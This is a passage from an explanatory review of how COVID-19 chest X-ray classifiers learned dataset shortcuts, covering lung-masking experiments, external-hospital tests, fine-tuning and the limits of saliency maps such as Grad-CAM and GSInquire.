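They then enlarged the masks step by step. For most conditions, performance dropped most only when the mask covered most of the image, and the AUC for pneumonia stayed above chance until the whole image was covered. They also ran the opposite experiment, starting with the lungs alone and adding surrounding tissue. The networks did about as well as on whole images only once this margin was wide. Unlike a single cut, gradual masking shows roughly how far from the lungs the useful information extends.

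PadChest comes from a single Spanish hospital, so a network could not have done well by recognising which collection an X-ray came from. It could still have used differences between patients at that hospital. For example, Sourget and colleagues found that pacemakers raised the network's score for an enlarged heart. Pacemakers are common in people with heart disease but don't enlarge the heart.

The radiology resident's failure to find most conditions in the images without lungs doesn't prove that those images held no medical information. This part of the study had only 75 images across all five versions, and the researchers picked them according to the network's scores instead of at random. The result also comes from a single doctor, who didn't know the projection and found some of the whole images difficult.

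### Innocent explanations

A network that uses areas outside the lungs is not necessarily taking a shortcut, because some of what lies there is medically relevant. For example, doctors look at the heart to diagnose enlargement. Fluid can collect in the space around the lungs, so it can remain visible after the lungs are cut out along their outline. The position of the diaphragm can also reflect disease, as well as how deeply the patient breathed in.

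The mask can miss some lung tissue. Part of each lung lies behind the heart on an X-ray, and segmentation networks don't always include it. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, found that their U-Net left this area out. Dense pneumonia makes the problem worse, because a lung full of white patches no longer looks dark. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier work in which segmentation failed on X-rays with extensive disease. The U-Net might then leave the diseased part of the lung in the "lungs removed" image. This is a particular concern for COVID-19, which often affects the outer parts of the lungs. Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, also warn that findings are often on the lungs' border.

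A study of lung masks of different sizes suggests that the tissue around the lungs is useful for diagnosis. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 10,486 NIH images to detect five conditions, including pneumonia but not COVID-19. They widened each lung mask by either 15 or 50 pixels, then deleted everything outside it. The networks consistently performed worse with the tighter mask. With the looser mask, which kept more of the heart and the tissue around the lungs, a ResNet50 did about as well as on whole images. The researchers attribute the difference to anatomical context. But the wider margin could also restore shortcuts, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

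Arias-Garzón and colleagues point out that intensive-care patients often have breathing tubes and heart-monitor cables, and that a network could learn to recognise these instead of the disease. This equipment is a sign of severe illness, but not of COVID-19 specifically. In a test meant to find infected people among new arrivals, relying on it would be a shortcut, like detecting a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it.

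The innocent explanations probably account for part of the results with the lungs cut out along their outline, but they are much less convincing for the COVIDx images in which boxes covered the lungs, including their edges. On those images, the five networks found an average of 89% of the COVID-19 cases and wrongly gave that label to only 4% of the other images. Radiologists and other readers in the Cochrane review, who saw entire X-rays, found an average of 73% of the cases and wrongly labelled 27% of the others. Their task was harder because everyone in those studies had suspected COVID-19. Even so, it is hard to think of a medical sign in the shoulders, neck and abdomen that would identify COVID-19 so reliably.

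Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues found another non-anatomical difference between pneumonia cases and controls, in the grey levels of the images. They took 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls from each of three datasets and compared how many pixels each image had at each grey level, ignoring where the pixels were. In PadChest and the RSNA dataset, the backgrounds alone formed clusters made up mostly of cases or mostly of controls, while the areas inside the lungs differed less. CheXpert showed no such obvious difference.

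They also proposed a stepwise masking test. Researchers train a network on the lungs alone and gradually add the background, then start again with the whole image and gradually remove the lungs. They argue that in an unbiased dataset, adding background should not improve accuracy, and removing the lungs should eventually reduce the AUC to 0.5. This standard is too strict for conditions that affect the heart or the space around the lungs, but it is more reasonable for COVID-19, provided the mask covers all the diseased tissue.

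### Lungs alone

Training only on the segmented lungs stops a network from using shortcuts in the background, but it doesn't make the network rely on signs of disease, because the lung pixels also contain clues to where an image came from. Many researchers have recommended segmentation, and some treat it as sufficient. For example, *Are Data Augmentation and Segmentation Always Necessary?* (April 2026) found that networks trained on whole COVID-19 X-rays responded to areas outside the lungs, and concluded that segmentation is needed for an "authentic classification".

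Teixeira and colleagues trained three kinds of network to identify the source of an X-ray instead of the disease, once on whole images and once on segmented lungs. They used 2,678 X-rays from eight sources, labeled as Cohen's repository, the RSNA set, or "other" for the remaining six. They checked every lung mask by eye and drew new ones where their U-Net had failed.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision (the share of positive labels that are correct). It is 1 when both are perfect and low when either is low. Averaged over Cohen's repository and the RSNA set, the best F1 score was 0.93 on whole images and 0.78 on lungs alone. Segmentation removed a good deal of the information about the images' source, but a lot remained.

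The result for Cohen's repository is the better evidence that a network can identify an image's source from the lungs alone. The repository supplied only 121 of the 536 test images, so labelling every image "Cohen" would give an F1 score of 0.37, while the best network reached 0.65 after segmentation. Teixeira and colleagues emphasise the result for the RSNA set, where the best F1 score was still 0.91 after segmentation, but that set supplied 386 of the test images, so labelling every image "RSNA" would give 0.84.

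Teixeira and colleagues acknowledge that disease and source overlapped in their data. Most of the COVID-19 images came from Cohen's repository and most of the normal images from the RSNA set, so a network that could detect COVID-19 would also be good at identifying the source. We therefore can't tell from this experiment how much of the 0.65 came from disease and how much from the way the images were made. Dack and Dai's experiment largely avoids this problem because none of their four collections was a COVID-19 collection.

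The same group also trained the three networks to diagnose. On the test images, which included 95 cases of COVID-19, segmentation lowered the F1 score for COVID-19 more than for the other two classes:

| Network | COVID-19, whole image | COVID-19, lungs alone | Normal, whole image | Normal, lungs alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
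| InceptionV3 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Teixeira and colleagues suspect that the networks had relied on the words "AP Portable", which bedside machines print on their images. Very ill patients are more likely to need those machines. Losing that text would explain why the COVID-19 score fell most, although the loss of the heart and the lungs' surroundings may have contributed. They consider the lower scores more realistic and the segmented networks more reliable. The scores are probably more realistic, but they don't by themselves show that the networks switched to using disease, because the networks may have lost their best shortcut and kept a weaker one.

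Several of the weaker shortcuts would remain after the lungs were cut out along their outline. Arias-Garzón and colleagues note that the X-ray machine affects an image's shades of grey, and that portable machines produce poorer images than fixed ones. These differences affect the whole image, including the lungs, and can correlate with the label even within one hospital.

For this reason, *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning* combines segmentation with histogram equalisation, which spreads each image's grey levels more evenly across the available range. Equalisation reduces differences in brightness and contrast between machines, but it doesn't remove the differences in fine texture that Dack and Dai's network mostly relied on.

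## What happens on X-rays from new hospitals?

Researchers can also test a classifier on unaltered X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of its training data. A classifier that detects COVID-19 in the lungs should still work reasonably well, while one that recognises which collection an image came from should fail, like the network that responded only to a white letter. Several groups ran such tests in 2020 and 2021, and their networks did much worse than on X-rays from the same sources as their training data. But a classifier that does rely on lung pathology can also lose accuracy at a new hospital, so researchers need to examine a drop more closely before counting it as evidence of a shortcut.

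### Hundreds of networks in Washington

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee published the best-known experiment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in May 2021, as *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Existing classifiers were hard to obtain because research groups tended to publish instructions instead of trained networks, as DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The same instructions can also produce different networks, because training is partly random. So the three researchers designed one network typical of dozens of studies, made small changes to it, and tested hundreds of versions.

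DeGrave and colleagues trained the networks on a dataset built the same way as those in the published papers. They tested each network internally on held-out images and externally on a second dataset, which stood in for new hospital systems. According to the Allen School, performance stayed high on the internal test, but accuracy was "reduced by half" on the external one. DeGrave and colleagues called this strong evidence that confounding had produced the internal scores.

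They then trained networks on the second dataset, whose images came from a single region. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, describes its positive and negative images as coming from similar sources, which should have left the networks fewer shortcuts to learn. Performance still fell on external data. The Allen School presents this as evidence against the common belief that similar sources make confounding less of a problem. However, two collections from one region can still come from different hospitals, machines and years.

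Janizek told Physics World that new network architectures had "a limited impact", whereas changing the data had a sizable one.

### What fell by half?

Neither the Allen School nor Diagnostic Imaging says which measure fell by half, and the possible readings are very different.

Suppose a network had an accuracy of 99% on the internal test. Half of that is 49.5%, about the accuracy of random guessing. If only a tenth of the patients in the external test had COVID-19, 49.5% would be far worse than the 90% achieved by calling everyone uninfected.

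Now suppose the measure was an AUC of 0.99. Halving the whole number gives 0.495, which is again chance. But an AUC of 0.5 is already worthless, so someone might reasonably halve only the 0.49 above it, which gives an external AUC of 0.745. A network with that score ranks the infected patient above the uninfected one in about three pairs out of four. Readers who correctly label 73% of infected and 73% of uninfected patients, the averages in the Cochrane review, would have an AUC of 0.73 calculated from their labels alone.

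So the same phrase could describe a network that had learned nothing useful or one about as good as a radiologist. It supports the claim that the drop was large, but not that the networks were guessing.

### Six collections, cropped to the lungs

Ben Ahmed and colleagues reported their AUCs in full in both their preprint and the published version, *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They used 655 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a hospital in Hannover, Germany, from Arkansas, and from BIMCV, a medical image bank in the Spanish region of Valencia. They compared these with 1,069 X-rays of other pneumonia from the NIH, CheXpert and PadChest, all taken before the pandemic. They left out the collection of children's X-rays that had spoiled earlier studies, and used images as close to the raw data as they could find.

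They also tried to remove letters, dates and arrows by using a U-Net to locate the lungs and cropping each X-ray to a rectangle around them. They discarded the image if the rectangle was less than half the size of the original or if the U-Net found no lungs. This removes less than cutting the lungs out along their outline, since the heart, the spine and anything printed across the chest stay in the picture.

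Ben Ahmed and colleagues used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They froze nearly all of it and trained only about 184,000 weights, roughly 1% of the total, so it had to classify the X-rays mainly with filters learned from everyday photographs. In the first experiment, they trained it on a mix of all six collections. It misclassified seven of 382 held-out images, and its AUC of 0.997 made them suspicious.

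Next they trained on one collection per class and tested on the collections they had left out. They did this twice.

| | German and NIH training images | Valencian training images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 images in training | 233 (Hannover) | 272 (BIMCV) |
| Pneumonia images in training | 283 (NIH) | 293 (PadChest) |
| Internal test, COVID-19 / pneumonia | 10 / 20 | 38 / 59 |
| Internal AUC | 1.00 | 0.96 |
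| External test, COVID-19 / pneumonia | 287 / 660 | 230 / 619 |
| External AUC | 0.38 | 0.63 |

The perfect score comes from only 30 images, so the network's true internal AUC may have been somewhat lower. The external AUC of 0.38 is much more certain because it comes from 947 images. The usual margin for sampling error is about 0.04 either way, so the external AUC is clearly below 0.5. Ben Ahmed and colleagues also report a p-value of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷⁰ for the difference between the two tests, but they used McNemar's test, which is meant for comparing two classifiers on the same images. They had tested one classifier on two different sets, though the gap is large enough to be clear without the p-value.

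However, sampling error covers only the choice of images. The external test used just two COVID-19 collections and two pneumonia collections, and the AUC might have been quite different with four others.

### How a network can do worse than guessing

A network that scores 0.38 must be following a real pattern that leads it to the wrong label, as Maguolo and Nanni's network did on masked images. The network trained on German and NIH images recognised 68% of the COVID-19 patients from Arkansas and 51% of those from Valencia. It was right about only 12% of the CheXpert patients, who had other kinds of pneumonia, and labelled the other 88% "COVID-19". CheXpert patients were therefore more likely to get that label than patients who had the disease. For the Valencian and CheXpert images, the AUC calculated from the labels alone is the average of 51% and 12%, or about 0.32.

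Ranking by collection alone could produce a similar result. Suppose a network ranked images only by how much they resembled the German ones, regardless of disease. If the CheXpert images resembled them most, followed by the two new COVID-19 collections and then PadChest, every COVID-19 image would rank below all 414 CheXpert images and above all 246 PadChest images. The AUC would be 246/660, or 0.37, close to the measured 0.38. Ben Ahmed and colleagues don't say how the PadChest images scored, so this is only an illustration.

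*Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*, a study from Turin, got a below-chance result in the same way. It trained a network to separate COVID-19 patients from uninfected ones, some of whom came from the RSNA set. The AUC was 0.95 when the test also used RSNA images and 0.33 when X-rays of children replaced them.

### Two collections from Valencia

Ben Ahmed and colleagues chose BIMCV and PadChest as the second pair of training collections because both come from the same regional health system and one team had processed them the same way. If the hospitals, scanners and software were alike, the network would have little to learn from except the disease.

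The internal AUC fell slightly, to 0.96, and the external AUC rose to 0.63. The researchers think the network may have learned some real signs of COVID-19, although most of its performance still seemed to come from confounders. That is a reasonable guess, but two things weaken the comparison with the first pair.

Only the Arkansas and CheXpert images appeared in both external tests, so the improvement from 0.38 to 0.63 may partly reflect easier collections. Each external collection also still contained only one class. A sign shared by several COVID-19 collections, such as newer machines or more bedside X-rays, could therefore carry over to new hospitals and raise the score even if the network ignored the lungs. Ben Ahmed and colleagues suspect something like this, because the network trained on Valencian images correctly classified 88% of the Arkansas patients. However, all of those patients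 had COVID-19, so a network that labels most X-rays as COVID-19 would also do well on them.

The two Valencian collections also differed more than their shared region suggests. PadChest's images come from one hospital before the pandemic. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) reports that BIMCV gathered its COVID-19 images from 11 hospitals between February and April 2020. The network could still use any difference between the two collections, such as the scanners or how ill patients were when they were X-rayed. Ben Ahmed and colleagues raise the possibility that a hospital might reserve one machine for its COVID-19 ward, which would let a network identify the patients by the machine.

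### Other reasons for a drop

A classifier that detected COVID-19 from lung pathology could also do worse at a new hospital, for reasons unrelated to shortcuts.

The most important difference between hospitals is probably how sick their patients are. A network trained on seriously ill patients learns what advanced disease looks like. If the new hospital mostly sees mild cases, many of its infected patients will have nothing visible on the X-ray, as was true of over half of the walk-in patients around New York. Both the network and a radiologist would miss them. Ben Ahmed and colleagues made their COVID-19 cases more severe than average by picking the image from the worst stage of each patient's illness, where the records allowed it.

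Patients' ages can affect a classifier's performance at a new hospital in two ways. Older patients more often have scars, enlarged hearts and other diseases that make pneumonia harder to pick out, so X-rays from a hospital with older patients may be more difficult to classify. A classifier can also use age as a shortcut. DeGrave gave the Allen School the example of a system that judges from the X-ray that someone is elderly and infers that they are more likely to have COVID-19. "The shortcut is not wrong per se," he said, but it isn't what a doctor expects the system to do, and it stops working where the ages of infected and uninfected patients differ from those in the training data.

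X-ray equipment can change how genuine signs of disease look on an image. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* describes a network trained three times to recognise COVID-19, using different combinations of images from two institutions and three manufacturers. The network kept its performance at the other institution when the X-ray devices had the same type of response function, the curve that relates the radiation reaching the detector to the brightness of a pixel, but it failed on devices with a different type. A hazy patch may look quite different after another manufacturer's processing, so a network could fail on new equipment even if it relied only on that patch.

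The labels may also mean different things in different datasets. Ben Ahmed and colleagues used laboratory tests to label COVID-19 cases, supported by radiologists' reports when available. The pneumonia labels in the NIH and CheXpert collections come from software that searched the text of radiologists' reports. If some of those labels are wrong, even a perfect classifier will appear to make mistakes.

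Networks for other chest conditions also commonly do worse on X-rays from new hospitals. Zech and colleagues trained pneumonia networks at single hospital systems, where patients with and without pneumonia came from the same place. On X-rays from a different system, the AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 in one case and from 0.802 to 0.717 in another. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that networks trained on any of four large collections did worse on the other three. The largest drops were in AUPRC, a measure that depends on how common a condition is in each collection and so can fall even when a network ranks patients just as well.

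A generalization gap therefore doesn't identify a shortcut. Ben Ahmed and colleagues say they had too few collections to attribute the whole gap to differences between sources, and didn't know how the images in some collections had been processed. They suggest comparing X-rays of the same patient from two places, which would hold the disease constant, but they had no such images.

### Why a shortcut is still the better explanation

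The other explanations account for a low external score, but not for a near-perfect internal one. Few signs on a chest X-ray are specific to COVID-19, so no one should be able to identify infected patients almost perfectly from their lungs. A network that falls from 0.80 to 0.70 could be relying on lung pathology and doing less well on unfamiliar X-rays, but that would not explain how another network scored 1.00 before its score fell.

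Milder disease, unfamiliar equipment and mistaken labels are also unlikely to explain a result below chance. They make the real signs harder to use, which pulls the AUC down towards 0.5 but would not normally push it well below. A difference in severity could do so. If the German COVID-19 patients were much sicker than the NIH pneumonia patients, the network might have learned that whiter lungs mean COVID-19, and then applied that rule to very sick CheXpert patients. This would still be a shortcut, because the severity of a patient's pneumonia doesn't reveal which infection caused it, but the network would be using signs of lung disease.

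Letters and arrows on the X-rays are unlikely to explain the whole problem. Cropping each image to a rectangle kept everything a classifier needs to detect pneumonia and removed most of what is usually printed around the edge, yet the classifier's internal score was still perfect and its score on X-rays from new hospitals still collapsed. The information irrelevant to the disease must have been largely inside the rectangle, perhaps in the contrast or fine texture that Dack and Dai's network could recognise.

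Testing two networks on the same external images can help show whether X-rays from new hospitals are simply harder to classify. If they are, both networks should do badly. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison on three outside collections. A network trained on COVIDx fell from a score of 1.00 to about 0.6, while one trained on patients from a single hospital system stayed close to its internal score of 0.78.

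### Taiwan and Turin

*A Cascaded Learning Strategy for Robust COVID-19 Pneumonia Chest X-Ray Screening* (Yeh, Cheng and colleagues, 2020), a Taiwanese study, includes a small comparison of the same kind. The researchers masked everything outside the lungs and then classified the images in two steps. The first step separated pneumonia from normal lungs. The second separated COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using mainly the regions that the first had marked as suspicious. They trained on public data, with COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository and all the others from PadChest and the RSNA set.

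| | AUC, public test images | AUC, Taiwanese hospital images |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia or normal | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| COVID-19 or other pneumonia | 0.88 | 0.40 |

The first step's performance barely dropped on images from two Taiwanese hospitals, but the second step failed. PadChest and the RSNA set had each supplied both normal and pneumonia images, so recognising the collection would not have helped much in training the first step. In the second step, recognising the collection was enough to get the answer. The hospitals, machines and patients were the same for both steps, so they can't easily explain why only the second failed. However, recognising COVID-19 is a harder task. The hospital test also had only five COVID-19 images, so the contrast between the steps is more informative than the 0.40. On a separate hospital set with 11 COVID-19 images, the AUC for the second step was 0.68, which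 is better than chance but still far below 0.88.

The Turin group, led by Enzo Tartaglione, had a better external test. For *Unveiling COVID-19 from CHEST X-Ray with Deep Learning*, they collected 447 X-rays of 386 patients who came to one radiology unit with fever or breathing problems during two weeks in March 2020. Because infected and uninfected patients came from the same unit and period, a network could not tell them apart by recognising the collection. The researchers isolated the lungs in every image and equalised the contrast, then compared networks trained on Cohen's repository.

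| Network | AUC, Cohen's repository | AUC, Turin | Sensitivity, Turin | Specificity, Turin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 91% | 20% |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.98 | 0.61 | 99% | 7% |
| COVID-Net | 0.85 | 0.55 | 12% | 98% |

The internal test had only 15 images, and the Turin test had 135. On the Turin images, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 classified almost everyone as infected, while COVID-Net classified almost everyone as uninfected. The Allen School mentions evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, although it isn't clear whether they used it for patients or only for research. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* later reported tests on data from several hospitals. Those results also contradicted the original reports, many of which had given AUCs above 0.90.

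Part of the drop in AUC in Turin came from a harder task. All the patients there had symptoms, and even a ResNet-18 trained on Turin patients reached an AUC of only 0.72 on others from the same hospital. With 135 test images, the difference between 0.72 and the 0.61 of the network trained elsewhere could be chance. On this evidence, that network was not much worse than a local one, and its internal AUC of 1.00 is the result that most needs explaining.

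Tartaglione and colleagues showed how a score like that can arise. They added X-rays of children to those of the uninfected Turin patients, trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture, and got an AUC of 0.97 on a test that also included children. On the Turin patients alone, the same network had an AUC of 0.66 and labelled 76% of the uninfected ones as infected. Most of the apparent accuracy had come from the children's X-rays, even though the researchers had removed everything outside the lungs from the images.

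### Adding images from the new hospital

If a network fails at a new hospital, an obvious remedy is fine-tuning, which means training it a little more on images from that hospital. Ben Ahmed and colleagues fine-tuned the network that had scored 0.38 on 80 COVID-19 images from BIMCV and 80 pneumonia images from CheXpert. Its accuracy rose from 51% to 98% on BIMCV images and from 12% to 94% on CheXpert images.

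The researchers suggest that the extra images helped the network ignore the quirks of each source and focus on meaningful features. But BIMCV supplied only COVID-19 images and CheXpert only pneumonia images, so the network could have improved just as much by learning what these two added collections look like. The researchers acknowledge that they had not shown it was using medically relevant features.

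Yeh and colleagues saw a similar recovery. After they added Taiwanese hospital images to the training data, the AUC for the second step rose from 0.40 to 0.975 on the small hospital test. Of the 21 COVID-19 images they added from the two hospitals, 16 came from the one that had contributed only COVID-19 patients. When they instead used a larger set from Taiwan's national health insurance, with 306 COVID-19 images and 3,069 of other pneumonia, sensitivity was 82% and specificity was 80%.

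Fine-tuning can therefore make a classifier accurate at a particular hospital without enabling it to detect COVID-19. To check whether it detects the disease, researchers would have to test the fine-tuned network on X-rays of both infected and uninfected patients from the same hospital, or on X-rays from yet another hospital. Ben Ahmed and colleagues report accuracy after fine-tuning only for the two collections that had supplied the extra images.

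## What do saliency maps show the classifiers using?

Several groups made saliency maps to find out which features the classifiers relied on, since a poor score at a new hospital can't show this. A saliency map estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a classifier's output, usually as a coloured layer over the X-ray with the most important areas in red. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee published maps that highlighted letters on the X-rays and the corners of the images, while the developers of COVID-Net published maps that highlighted the lungs. The highlighted letters are stronger evidence of what a classifier used, because they have no medical meaning, whereas the lung fields contain both signs of disease and traces of where the image came from.

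### How the maps are made

The simplest method calculates how much the classifier's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. This quantity, called the gradient, is calculated for every pixel. The resulting map is as detailed as the X-ray, but it can mislead. If a white letter has already raised the score to its maximum, making the letter brighter barely changes the score, so its gradient is near zero even though the letter determined the result.

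A method called expected gradients reduces this problem by comparing the X-ray with reference images. It blends the X-ray with a reference image in varying proportions and calculates the gradients for each blend. It then multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference in brightness between the two images and averages the results over many blends and references.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced the method that appears most often in the COVID-19 studies below. Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one records where in the image a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM first gives feature map *k* a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score *y* over the map's *Z* cells:

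αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value in row *i* and column *j*. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together, and replaces every negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose a network has three feature maps with four cells each. The first responds to white letters and has a 4 in the top left cell. The second responds to hazy patches and has a 2 in the bottom left and a 1 in the bottom right. The third responds to a texture typical of NIH images and has a 3 in the top right. All other cells are 0. If the weights for "COVID-19" are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, the weighted totals are 2 in the top left, 1 in the bottom left, 0.5 in the bottom right and −1.5 in the top right. ReLU then changes the negative total to 0. The saliency map is therefore brightest over the letter and blank over the texture, even though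 the texture had a large effect on the score.

Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values from their saliency maps to show only the evidence for the chosen class. This is a drawback when a classifier chooses a class by ruling out the others. Maguolo and Nanni suspected that their network labelled an X-ray "COVID-19" whenever it did not resemble the NIH or CheXpert images. Such a label would depend on features missing from the X-ray, which a map can't mark.

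Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In a VGG network the last grid has 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224-pixel image. The DenseNet-121 in a study discussed below had a 10 × 10 grid. If an X-ray shows 40 centimetres of the patient, each cell in that grid is 4 centimetres wide, larger than most laterality markers. Software smooths the grid when enlarging it to fit the X-ray, which makes the map look more precise than it is.

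LIME estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the classifier's score without using gradients. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, makes many copies with random patches blacked out, and records the score for each copy. It then fits a simple model in which each visible patch adds a fixed amount to the score. For example, a network might give an X-ray a score of 0.9, which falls to 0.3 without the corner and to 0.8 without the lungs. LIME would assign 0.6 to the corner and 0.1 to the lungs, leaving 0.2 for everything else. Because the training images didn't contain these black patches, LIME has the same weakness as a masking test on a network trained on whole images.

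### Markers, corners and the diaphragm

DeGrave and colleagues applied saliency maps to the networks that had lost so much accuracy on external data. According to the Allen School, the maps tended to emphasise laterality markers, the image corners and the diaphragm, in addition to or instead of the lung fields.

The highlighted laterality markers are the clearest evidence that the classifiers used something other than lung pathology, because no doctor would use a marker to diagnose an infection. The evidence from the corners is almost as strong, since they usually contain text, background or part of a shoulder. The diaphragm is harder to interpret, since its position can reflect lung disease.

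The Allen School writes elsewhere in its account that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators", but the words "in addition to" imply that they responded to the lungs as well as to markers. The maps support the weaker claim that the networks used features with no dependable link to the disease. Ben Ahmed and colleagues summarise the study as showing that the networks used areas outside the lungs to classify most of the images.

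Janizek warned that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays. "Problems only become clear once you look at many images," he told the Allen School. For example, if a network relies on a marker in 20% of images, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that five random images will include none of those. With 50 random images, the chance is about 1 in 70,000. If researchers pick the five images themselves, perhaps because the maps look sensible, the sample cannot be used to estimate how often the problem occurs.

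In *Localized Shortcut Removal* (2022), Müller, Jacobs and colleagues found a similar pattern on COVID-QU-Ex, a public dataset of healthy, COVID-19 and pneumonia X-rays. Their Grad-CAM maps showed that a ResNet18 relied mostly on the corners, mainly on areas with text. They then placed a second network, called a lens, in front of the classifier and trained it to make the classifier fail by repainting small parts of each image, with a penalty for changing more than 0.25% of the image. Because of this penalty, the lens mostly erased letters and markers, and the classifier had to learn from what remained. Grad-CAM then marked more relevant areas, including the lungs.

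The repainting is useful evidence because it shows which small details the lens removed to make the classifier fail. The new maps are less convincing as evidence that the classifier stopped relying on shortcuts. Müller and colleagues had no COVID-19 X-rays known to be free of shortcuts, so they could not check whether accuracy on clean images had improved, as it had in their experiments with artificial shortcuts in ordinary photographs. They designed the lens for small, localised shortcuts, and it would leave differences in contrast or texture across the whole image mostly unchanged.

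### The case for COVID-Net

By contrast, Wang and Wong, who developed COVID-Net, concluded that their network was "not relying on improper information" such as markup symbols or objects outside the body. They used GSInquire, in which a second program probes the network with an X-ray, records how its parts respond, and produces a picture of the areas that were critical to the decision. In several example images of COVID-19 patients, these areas were mainly in the lungs. For correctly detected cases, they often corresponded to signs that radiologists look for, such as ground-glass opacities.

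A few examples are too little evidence for that conclusion. The published maps were also all of COVID-19 patients. In COVIDx, most normal and pneumonia images came from the RSNA set, so a network could have learned to recognise that set and label other images as COVID-19. Maps of the RSNA images would have been more likely to reveal such a rule. Wang and Wong had also cropped out some of the printed text that a map might have highlighted.

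Pavlova, Terhljan and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-Net CXR-2*, repeated the audit for a new version of the network, developed with 19,203 X-rays of 16,656 patients. Its sensitivity was 95.5% on a test with 200 COVID-19 images and 200 others. They argue that GSInquire is easier to interpret than Grad-CAM because it identifies specific areas that affect the decision, while a heat map shows only relative importance. Two radiologists, with more than 10 and 19 years of experience, reviewed selected cases and found the areas GSInquire identified consistent with their own readings.

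A saliency map that matches a radiologist's reading is better evidence than one with a red patch somewhere in the lungs. But both radiologists co-authored the study, and the cases were selected. COVID-19 pneumonia often appears in the lower and outer parts of both lungs, so a map that always marked those parts would agree with a radiologist fairly often. To check for this, the researchers could have compared each map with the radiologists' markings for a different patient.

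COVID-Net's later results are another reason to be cautious about its saliency maps. It did little better than chance on the patients in Turin, and the versions that Sadre and colleagues retrained remained accurate with the lungs removed from the images. The original maps did not reveal either problem, but these results do not prove the maps wrong, because the networks in those experiments were trained differently.

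Many other groups used maps in the same way. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* lists several COVID-19 systems with built-in explanations, including one whose developers used Grad-CAM to establish trust. Teixeira and colleagues describe a study that combined lung segmentation with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that traces a score back through the network to the pixels. The LRP maps marked areas that radiologists had also identified as potentially important. This supports the classifier, but because the lungs were segmented first, the maps could hardly have marked a corner or a letter outside them.

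### Maps that followed whatever was left

Sadre and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for the ResNet-50 networks they trained on the five versions of COVIDx. The maps typically marked the lungs when they were visible, but marked other areas, such as the stomach and arms, when the lungs were missing. The researchers found this hard to interpret and suggested that what the maps highlight "may be arbitrary".

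A less drastic explanation is that the maps for images without lungs may be accurate but describe different networks, since each version of the dataset had its own network. The experiment still undermines lung-centred maps as reassurance, because the ResNet-50 that produced them was hardly more accurate than the one trained on images without lungs. A dataset can therefore contain a very effective shortcut even when a network trained on it produces sensible-looking maps.

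Sadre and colleagues present their result as a challenge to COVID-Net's maps, which they describe as Grad-CAM maps. But Wang and Wong made those maps with GSInquire, so the experiment doesn't test that method directly.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the network they had fine-tuned with images from new hospitals, to check whether it now relied on signs of disease. They expected a sound classifier to rely mainly on pixels in the lung fields, and one that used shortcuts to rely on irrelevant areas. The maps were inconclusive, so the researchers could not tell whether the network still used shortcuts.

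Their images may have made the question difficult to answer. Cropping had left few areas outside the lungs for a coarse map to highlight. If the remaining shortcut was the contrast or texture of the whole image, it would also have been present in the lung fields, so a map would have looked much the same whether the classifier relied on pathology or on the shortcut.

### Why a network finds two X-rays similar

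In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts at an earlier stage, in the kind of network that classifiers are built on. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. They studied PubMedCLIP, which other researchers had trained to match medical images with their captions. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which developers can use for many tasks. If the representation contains a lot of information about printed text, every classifier built on it may use that text as a shortcut.

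Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 NIH X-rays, none showing COVID-19, with 535 from Cohen's repository on GitHub, of which 342 showed COVID-19. They trained a classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations and tested it on patients who were not in the training data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 88.6%. The result looked much worse when they separated the sources.

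| Test images | COVID-19 / other | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 70 / 70 | 88.6% | 14% |
| Cohen's repository only | 70 / 25 | 75.2% | 40% |

The classifier was right about all 45 NIH images, so every false alarm came from the repository's 25 negative images. It got 10 of those wrong, a rate of 40%, though with so few images the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The overall rate of 14% is misleading because adding 430 more NIH images that the classifier labelled correctly would have lowered it to 2% without improving the classifier.

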